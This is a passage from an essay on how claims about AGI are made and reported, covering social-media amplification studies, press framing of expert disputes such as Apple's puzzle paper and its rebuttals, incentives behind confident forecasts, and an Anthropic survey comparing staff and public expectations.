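On the day the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* was released, Tao (2026) presented the "long-awaited" declaration on Mastodon. He explained that mathematicians had left many of their values unstated, which was becoming risky now that powerful AI could over-optimise the goals people gave it. He had commented on an early version but was not in the working group. A reader copied his signing statement into an online discussion of the declaration: "I wholeheartedly endorse the statements and recommendations in this declaration." The month before the release, he had co-authored a paper with Barreto and Price that used AI to resolve Erdős problem 1196.

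The figure of 150 was also soon out of date. Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* reported more than 1,500 signatures in the second week of June, and the list had 4,443 names by July. The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many mathematicians doubt AI's abilities, because people could sign for any of the declaration's concerns.

The passage most relevant to AGI disappeared. The declaration notes that companies train models to prove theorems partly because they assume the skills will carry over to general reasoning, and says that measuring that reasoning with particular mathematical tasks is misleading. Marcus made a similar argument about the Riemann proof. A mathematician can hold this view and still think AI proves theorems extremely well, so Tao can consistently be both impressed and worried.

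### What experiments on feeds have found

These cases show how a claim can change, but not whether platforms favour the more divisive version. Researchers have tested that in experiments, though with political content.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for about 800 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. One contained posts that the platform's algorithm chose, largely by predicting what users would click on, like or reply to. The other contained the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% in the algorithmic feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones. The study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification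 of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), measured immediate reactions, so it can't show whether the feed had a lasting effect on users' views.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that were hostile to the other party or supported undemocratic actions, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer when people saw fewer such posts and about two points colder when they saw more. That is a small change for one person, but the researchers compare it to about three years of the long-term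 trend in these feelings in the United States.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in polarisation. This is compatible with the result from Piccardi's team because the two studies changed different things. Piccardi's team changed only the position of particular hostile posts, while the chronological feed altered many things at once, including showing people more political content on both platforms.

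Wording may also affect how far a post spreads. William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. This correlation doesn't show that the words caused the retweets. A later pooled estimate by Brady and Jay Van Bavel was lower, at about 13% per word, and Jason Burton and colleagues (2021) did not find the pattern consistently in other sets of tweets.

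All this research is about politics, where people have a party to support and often dislike the other one. An argument about world models may not produce the same reactions. Research on AI posts has mostly measured other things, such as sentiment. Kunihiro Miyazaki and colleagues analysed about three million tweets about generative AI up to March 2023 and found that sentiment was generally positive, with illustrators a clear exception. Nobody appears to have reranked posts about AGI and measured the effect on when readers expect AGI or on their opinion of the other side.

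A case from autumn 2026 shows why the lack of such a study matters. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* credits the post with starting a political debate, though well-known people had given similar warnings for years. His language was moral and emotional, but Prospect suggests that growing public unease about AI could also explain the reaction. A colleague who supported him, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. The figure is alarming, but it gives readers some idea of how likely he thinks extinction is, which the word "could" does not.

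### Correcting errors in public

Platforms also speed up corrections that would once have taken months. Bloom challenged OpenAI's claim within hours, and he had the authority to do so because he ran the website in question. The Christmas claim about problem 333 was corrected just as quickly. Volunteers checked the code for the Riemann proof within a day of its release.

Corrections are easier to follow on Bloom's website than on X because each problem has its own page, where a correction stays below the claim. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress on problem 1102. Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but he accepted the argument the same day after van Doorn defended it. On X, the OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts, which stopped the error from spreading further but left readers to learn about it from screenshots and other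 people's descriptions.

After GPT-5 found solutions in old papers, Bloom, Tao and others on the site also began posting notes when a model could find no existing solution to a problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes these notes as a "soft certificate" that the answer is probably not in the literature. The notes make people less likely to mistake an old result for a new one, and they record negative results that rarely spread on their own.

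This depends on experts having time to read what people post. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he now sees many AI-written papers, 100 to 200 pages long, that their authors can't check and no human will ever read. Tao has stepped away from the site to get on with his own work.

AAAI asks in its 2025 report whether expert opinion can have any effect on exaggerated claims, given how social media rewards clicks. Of the respondents who answered its questions on hype, 78% wanted the research community to organise fact-checking of claims about AI. Fact-checkers could easily have handled Weil's post, which one well-informed person refuted in a single reply. They would have had more trouble with Sutskever's interview, because the people who misread him could quote him accurately.

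## How the press reports expert disagreement

Journalists can also quote every expert accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of a dispute, because they choose whose remarks to put side by side and how to contrast them. Media researchers call these choices framing. Four frames are common in news about AGI: a conflict between two famous people, a balance between two sides, a reversal in which experts change their minds, and a verdict that settles the matter.

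### Conflict, balance, reversal and verdict

The conflict frame presents a difference of opinion as a quarrel. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) opened with LeCun calling Alexandr Wang "inexperienced" and traced the outburst to a disagreement about scaling, but did not report Wang's own views on scaling. It called LeCun's doubts "more or less consensus" without offering evidence, and described the opposing view as a belief that bigger clusters of chips would somehow lead to a "magical AI god". Few supporters of scaling would describe their view that way.

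Balanced reports quote both sides. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* set Brockman's estimate of "70 to 80% there" against Marcus's view that society was betting a trillion dollars on a confusion. Marcus had said this in a lecture in October 2025, about half a year earlier, so he was not answering Brockman, though R&D World did give the lecture's date. Quoting one speaker from each end can't show readers how many experts hold either view or something in between. The same article could have been written whether experts were evenly split or doubters outnumbered believers three to one.

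Stories about experts reversing their views depend on what those experts believed before. In March 2026, Marcus announced such a reversal by OpenAI's chief executive in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman had said he would bet that researchers could find an architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, an older type of network. Someone could make that bet and still believe that transformers would eventually lead to AGI. Marcus had better grounds for noticing a change of tone, since Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Marcus also counted LeCun among the people no longer on board with scaling, even though LeCun had argued against it since the beginning of the ChatGPT era. Stories about forecasters who change their predicted dates can also present the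 change as a reversal.

Reporters who use the verdict frame present the argument as over, as Live Science did when it reported the AAAI survey under a "dead end" headline. They leave out the conditions under which a finding holds, and coverage of Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments is the clearest example.

### Was Fortune fair to Hassabis?

Kahn's article from Davos in January 2026 had a headline about a clash between "AI luminaries", though they mostly spoke at different events. Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage, Hassabis elaborated at a later Google-sponsored talk, and LeCun spoke at another venue. Altman, whose views Kahn also summarised, was not at Davos.

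Kahn's article then grouped Hassabis with LeCun as experts who had asserted that LLMs "are not a path to human-level intelligence". Whether that was fair depends on what the phrase means.

| Claim | LeCun | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems are well short of human-level intelligence | Agreed | Agreed |
| Models built exactly like today's will not reach AGI | Agreed | Agreed |
| AGI needs a completely different approach | Agreed | Said "maybe" one or two breakthroughs |
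| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade | Gave no such forecast | Agreed |

The grouping is accurate for the first two claims, but most readers would take "not a path" to mean the third, which Hassabis didn't say. If an LLM with one or two additions would be an AGI, LLMs are part of the path to AGI.

Kahn corrected most of this himself by writing that LeCun "went further" and including Hassabis's 50% figure and list of what was missing. Anyone who finished the article could work out how the two men differed, but someone who stopped after the opening would have thought that Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, rejected LLMs.

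The dates are also easy to misread. Besides the 50% chance "within the decade", Kahn reported that Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, which means between 2031 and 2036. The two statements fit together well if "within the decade" means the next ten years, but less well if it means by the end of 2030. Hassabis and Amodei also disagree less than it seems, and could both be right, because the Nobel-level research that Amodei predicted within two years would not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI.

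### Apple's puzzles

In early June 2025, days before Apple's annual developer conference, six of the company's researchers released a paper on reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to know what happens when a problem gets harder while its rules stay the same. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger or smaller, and wrote simulators to check every move:

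| Puzzle | Task | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap rows of red and blue checkers by sliding and jumping | About 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs | 11 |
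| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | By 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 | Rises roughly with the number of blocks |

The reasoning models were o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model related to R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and one illegal move made an answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answered without a chain of thought. These versions did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also failed on the hardest.

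As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Claude could nearly always complete the 31 moves for five disks but failed at a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web may contain few examples of larger river puzzles. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning.

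### Objections and replies

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days, and Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The rebuttal's most damaging point was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of the river-crossing puzzle. These versions had six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but no solution exists for more than five pairs with a boat that size.

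Lawsen's second objection was that long answers don't fit within the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so n disks need roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000 limit that Apple used, but thirteen need about 82,000. Eight disks need only about 2,550. An earlier version of the rebuttal had put the maximum at six or seven disks by assuming that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected this and argued instead that models cut their answers short before they have to. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

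Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted there were too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but weaker evidence that they could carry it out, because the program is a standard exercise they had probably seen in training.

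In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the tower puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models had already failed at three pairs and eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th of 255, so the models were making illegal moves, not just abbreviating their answers. They compared a model that uses a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

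An independent test found that each side was partly right. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length could not be the obstacle. The model still failed at around eight disks. On river puzzles that have a solution, however, it could ferry 100 pairs in a boat for four, and it had little trouble with the two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

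*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation of the tower results. It reproduces the collapse with shuffled disk labels, which rule out a memorised solution, and finds that accuracy falls as it would if small random errors were accumulating. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model that got each move wrong 1% of the time would solve 53% of six-disk puzzles, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The model is equally good at every move, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so on a chart the drop looks like a sudden loss of reasoning. The same error rate can't explain the river puzzles, because the model would still complete an 11-move crossing about 90% of the time.

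### How the headlines put it

Most readers heard about the result before this argument took place. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) took its most striking phrase from the paper but replaced puzzles with "complex problems", a much broader term. Its subheading called the paper "pretty devastating" and connected it to the race for AGI. The article did mention that the researchers considered the focus on puzzles a limitation. It also listed o3 and Gemini among the models tested, but Apple had tested the smaller o3-mini and no version of Gemini.

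Other outlets chose stronger verdicts. Tangermann's *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water* applied the criticism to "the Entire AI Industry". TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* reported that most models handled two or three disks, which understates the ability of models that could manage five. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) had a milder headline and named the right models, but its first sentence suggested that these systems "aren't truly reasoning at all". ACS's *Puzzles break advanced AI models Apple research finds* had the most accurate headline and one of the plainest.

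The words "pretty devastating" came from Marcus's newsletter. The next day The Guardian (2025) ran an opinion piece by him, and he made the same case in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. A reader who saw all three might have remembered three critical articles without noticing that they made one critic's case. Marcus was more careful than the headlines in one respect, because he conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, though he added that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably.

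Some other reactions don't fit a story with two sides. Conffab's *The illusion of “The Illusion of Thinking”* (2026), a republished essay, doubts that language models are on the path to superintelligence but still objects to the Apple paper, partly because Tower of Hanoi seems a poor test. The programmer Simon Willison didn't care whether LLMs were the road to AGI, only whether they were useful, and he already found them useful. A report that sorted reactions into for and against the Apple paper would have wrongly grouped the essay with those who think LLMs lead to superintelligence, and would have had no place for Willison's view.

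### What later models do on such puzzles

Newer models get further, though they still fail when the puzzles become large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at several levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were much steadier than the others on river crossings. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the fourth level, and every model eventually failed at Checker Jumping. Utsho and colleagues interpret sudden collapse as a sign of brittle pattern-matching. But the formula they give for accumulating errors also predicts a sudden collapse, so the shape of the curve can't be used to tell whether brittle pattern-matching or accumulating errors is the cause.

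Blocks World has become easier for language models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on its block-stacking tasks, and studies how close their plans come to the shortest possible.

The most striking result on Tower of Hanoi came from changing the system around the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a fresh copy of a small model for one move at a time, and repeats the question until one answer leads the others by k votes. If each answer has a probability p of being right, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with this probability:

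P(right move) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the system would make about one error in 970,000 moves and finish the whole tower about a third of the time. A lead of four votes would cut errors to one in 96 million and raise the chance of finishing to about 99%. The result shows that the collapse reported in the headlines was not a limit on what LLMs can do as parts of a larger system. However, Meyerson and colleagues had to divide the task into steps beforehand, so it doesn't show that a model can plan a million moves by itself.

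Researchers have since moved to testing models on harder puzzles. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they attempted on each benchmark in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). By October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50 extremely hard Sudokus. Fourteen of its 23 failures occurred because it reached the output limit before answering. Lawsen's distinction between running out of space and reasoning badly therefore still matters, and a headline giving only the 54% success rate would leave it out.

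### Old quotations in new stories

A quotation can mislead when it appears without its date. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by TechRadar on 3 October 2026, featured his remark that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet had said this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. The article mentioned a podcast but not the year.

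OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months after the interview. In September 2026, weeks before the quotation reappeared, GPT-6 Astra far outscored earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, the test from Chollet's foundation. A reader who took the remark as new would have thought Chollet was responding to those results.

He may still stand by what he said. He complained that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their research and had drawn attention away from everything except LLMs. High scores don't refute that, because progress might have been faster still without OpenAI. The "five to 10 years" is an estimate of lost time, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a forecast like the one Hassabis gave at Davos.

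Reusing old material does no harm when the date is clear. Conffab published its essay on the Apple paper in March 2026, nine months after the events, but its first sentence dates the paper to "early June 2025". TechRadar could have dated its material with a similar line.

### A report that kept some of the uncertainty

Agence France-Presse (AFP) did better in 2025. Barfield's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* contrasted optimistic statements by Altman and Amodei with the AAAI survey, and kept the survey's reference to "scaling up current approaches". It also kept the "could" in Amodei's claim that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and quoted Kristian Kersting, a researcher in Darmstadt, who thought companies were exaggerating to justify their investments.

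Barfield then gave a reason to doubt that explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, people at companies and universities could sincerely disagree. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that AGI would deserve serious preparation even if it came much later than the executives expected.

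The article's account of the survey is sound, but the division in its headline is less well supported. LEAP's later comparisons found that an expert's profession explains little of the disagreement, and two chief executives are a poor sample of the people who work in industry. Barfield mentioned Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about the dangers of powerful AI, as exceptions to academic scepticism, but someone can fear powerful AI without thinking that scaling will produce it. A photo caption also changed "current approaches" to "LLMs".

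### Studies of AI news and its readers

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study predates ChatGPT and didn't measure coverage of AGI timelines, but it suggests one reason executives' forecasts are so familiar.

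The psychologist Derek Koehler tested the effect of balance in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. Adding the AAAI's 76% to an article that quotes one believer and one doubter may therefore not correct the impression of an even split.

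Other research suggests that readers tolerate uncertainty better than disagreement among experts. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed 48 studies of how people respond to uncertainty in science communication. Descriptions of experts disagreeing often had negative effects, such as lower trust or belief, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on subjects such as migration and unemployment. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and vague verbal warnings reduced it more.

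None of these experiments used AGI forecasts, which are far less certain than unemployment figures. But if readers respond to AGI forecasts in the same way, an editor would lose little trust by opening with Hassabis's 50% estimate, and might lose more by opening with a clash between experts.

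## Why people make confident claims about general intelligence

Reporters can only open a story with a range or a probability if their sources give them one, and many sources prefer to sound certain. Sounding certain can bring money, colleagues, readers and influence to people on every side of the argument.

### Who gains from confidence

AI companies have the most obvious incentive to make confident claims, since they must pay for chips and data centres years before they know what the resulting models will earn. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) argue that predictions such as AGI by 2027 have provided the reason for a boom in capital spending. Anthropic's backers expected a stock-market listing to value the company at $2 trillion. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* says that price rests almost entirely on what the technology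 will do rather than what it has done.

Confidence also helps with hiring, because a company that expects to build AGI soon can offer researchers a part in a historic event. Semafor dismissed the "superintelligence" label on Meta's new AI team as marketing, but the label may also attract job candidates.

Confident claims can also bring influence over policy. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited it when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that he presented it as the view of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided. Companies also try to shape laws directly. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that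 would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Lawmakers have more reason to listen to a company if they believe its products will soon transform the country.

People developing alternatives to LLMs also need money. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Investors have less reason to fund a different approach if they think LLMs will soon reach AGI, so LeCun's doubts about LLMs are as useful to AMI Labs as Altman's optimism is to OpenAI. Academics who apply for grants to study world models or neurosymbolic AI have a similar but smaller incentive.

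For independent critics and people who warn of danger, the reward is mostly attention. Marcus has a widely read newsletter and several books. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its claim with little qualification. A writer known for one clear position gets invitations to defend it and may lose readers by softening it.

Overconfidence also does harm, often to people who weren't overconfident themselves. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, blames careless enthusiasm for the collapse in funding that followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The collapse hurt careful researchers as well as those who had made the boldest claims.

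### What an incentive can and can't show

People on all sides accuse one another of self-interest. Kersting, the Darmstadt researcher who thinks companies exaggerate to justify their investments, told AFP that the companies' warnings about AI's dangers serve the same purpose. Barfield quotes him as saying that the companies are in effect claiming AI is so dangerous that only they can operate it. The investor Marc Andreessen has called some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors.

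If optimism and alarm can both sell AI, a commercial motive can explain almost anything an executive says. Amodei made a similar point when a critic listed decisions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated principles. In response, he listed costly decisions that seemed to support those principles and, thezvi reports, noted that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of those decisions too.

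An incentive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false or that the speaker doesn't believe it. Suppose an executive would have predicted AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence. The prediction would then be equally likely whether or not it was true, so it shouldn't move listeners' views in either direction. Listeners can still examine the loss records and test results the executive cites, since the incentive doesn't make those less accurate.

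Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. With the listing weeks away, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He added that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive. These remarks are hard to explain as salesmanship, though they don't weaken his forecasts, which are about what AI will be able to do.

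People's beliefs about AGI can also come before their financial incentives. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that optimists are more likely to join AI companies, which reverses the usual accusation that working for these companies makes people optimistic. Similarly, LeCun was already arguing that LLMs would not lead to AGI while he worked for Meta, which was building them, so his belief can't have come from AMI Labs' funding. Rewards may still affect how forcefully people state views they already hold, and which views reach the public.

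Confidence can also come from beliefs about history, with no reward involved. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had been extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini argue that much of today's disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technology in general speeds up or levels off. An expert in transformers has no special knowledge of the last question. Temperament may matter too. Hinton has said that he worries about extinction partly because he is "mildly depressed".

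### Forecasts that attract resources

A forecast about a technology can affect whether people build it. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, study how this happens. A bold forecast persuades investors and governments to fund equipment and researchers, and the resulting progress makes the next bold forecast easier to believe. Eventually companies that doubt the forecast may join in because they fear falling behind if it is right. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to use it as a target when planning new products.

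In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) connects AI forecasts with the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Merton's example, customers of a sound bank believe it is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Fisher and Severini describe a related effect in AI, where the belief that AGI will transform society pressures companies and countries to build it first.

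The flow of money and attention into AI fits this idea well. Senator cites more than $252 billion in corporate AI investment in 2024. He also counted the papers at AAAI's annual conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Forecasts were only part of the cause, because ChatGPT had meanwhile shown what such models could already do.

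It is less clear whether the resources will make the forecasts come true. Belief is enough to cause a bank run, but building AGI also requires a method that works. In 1985 alone, companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems. Senator names four prominent companies that specialised in building them, and none still exists. The programs were expensive to maintain and unreliable outside the cases their rules covered, and more money didn't change that. Extra spending on LLMs has so far produced better models, but this depends on the method as well as the money.

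Expectations can also distort comparisons between methods. If one approach gets a hundred times the funding of another, it will probably produce better results, even if the other would have done equally well with the same support. Chollet raised a similar concern when he complained that OpenAI had drawn attention away from everything except LLMs. AMI Labs' $1 billion makes the comparison a little fairer, but it is only about 0.4% of total corporate AI investment in 2024.

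A forecast can even make itself less likely to come true. Jedlička argues that people who expect AI to disrupt their lives may organise to resist it, a possibility forecasters often leave out. A company that persuades the public that AGI is near may attract both investors and opponents.

### Who counts as an expert

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the way scientists separate science from non-science, often to protect their authority or funding. In one of his cases, anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh tried to keep the university closed to phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull.

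LeCun did something similar in January 2026 when he called Alexandr Wang "inexperienced". Wang had built a training-data company and had not come up through academic research. That background may affect whether he can run a research laboratory, but it has little to do with their disagreement, which was about whether scaling works.

Boundary-work is harder to avoid with AGI than with most scientific subjects, because nobody has studied an AGI. Fisher and Severini note that political leaders tend to defer to a loose group of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. They want a broader definition of expertise, since knowing how today's models work isn't enough to determine what a future system will be like or how society will respond.

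Widening the group risks giving everyone's opinion equal weight. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that scientists' advice is valuable because of what they do and know as scientists, rather than because of who they are or where they work. His argument suggests asking what experience a particular claim about AGI requires. An engineer who has managed large training runs is well placed to predict whether next year's loss will be lower, but much less so to predict when machines will do most jobs. A cognitive scientist may know better than either an engineer or an executive how people learn from a few examples.

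### Are the people closest to AI the most certain?

In his 1990 book on missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that doubts about the missiles' accuracy depended on people's distance from the work. He distinguished three groups:

- The engineers who produced the knowledge had private doubts, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind each figure.
- People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the engineers' figures had few doubts.
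- Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival technology, such as bombers, had many.

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, concluded from several pieces of research that people at a middle distance from a technology are more confident in it than those closest to it or furthest from it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, this middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

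The pattern may not be universal. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen (2005) studied climate modellers and found that some were less alert to their models' weaknesses than colleagues who worked with weather observations. These modellers had invested years in their models, which they used as well as built.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues), which Anthropic published in October 2026, offers a partial test for AI by comparing the expectations of American adults with those of the company's staff. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll. The figures on scientific studies come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

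| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over 50% |

These answers seem at first to contradict the certainty trough, because expectations rise steadily with closeness to AI. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Of the Americans who had never tried AI tools, 28% expected AI to manage at least seven of the tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used AI at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff.

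But the survey measured what people expected, not how sure they were. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery was 60% likely by 2030, they could all say they expected one without any of them being very certain. "Never", however, is an extremely confident answer about a technology's future. Between 19% and 40% of Americans gave it, depending on the task, compared with at most 2% of staff.

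The questionnaire also gave the two groups different ways to express doubt. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the full study, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. If they had counted them on the Nobel question, the public's 39% would have been between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so an employee with the private doubts that MacKenzie describes had no good way to record them.

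A better test would compare employees with one another. If AI follows MacKenzie's pattern, the researchers who train Claude should be less certain about its future than their colleagues in sales, law or recruitment. The headline figures combine all these groups. It would also be hard to separate producers from users neatly, because Anthropic's researchers are both, as Lahsen's modellers were: they use Claude to build its successors.

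### Why the staff expect more

Staff may expect faster progress because they know more. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and can often try models before release. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. TecnoAndroid objects that better access should also have made staff think more highly of today's AI, yet the two groups agreed about AI's present ability in scientific studies. This may be partly because people who have watched several models improve from the inside learn more about the pace of progress than about the limits of current models.

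Selection could also produce a large gap. Suppose that 39% of potential recruits expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the same share as the general public, and that working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind. For 91% of staff to expect one, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as non-believers to join and stay. That effect is strong but not absurd for a company that employs a tiny fraction of the workforce and exists to build advanced AI. Technical training alone explains much less. On average, American workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% for all workers and 75% for Anthropic's staff.

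A third possible explanation is financial interest, which the survey can't separate from the other two. Asking recruits the same questions before they start and again a year later would help. Selection would show up in their first answers, and the effects of knowledge or financial interest would show up in how those answers changed. Public opinion may also be shifting by itself. In September, 44% of the 7,613 adults Morning Consult surveyed expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

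MacKenzie's theory also does not separate confidence that a technology will work from confidence that it will turn out well, though the two have diverged in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that most users find AI only modestly useful, while many of the people who build it fear that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Most of Anthropic's staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. The staff were therefore more confident than the public in AI's abilities and more worried about jobs.

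### Why listeners reward confidence

Few listeners can check a forecast about 2040, so they look for other signs that the speaker knows the subject. One sign they use is the speaker's confidence, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

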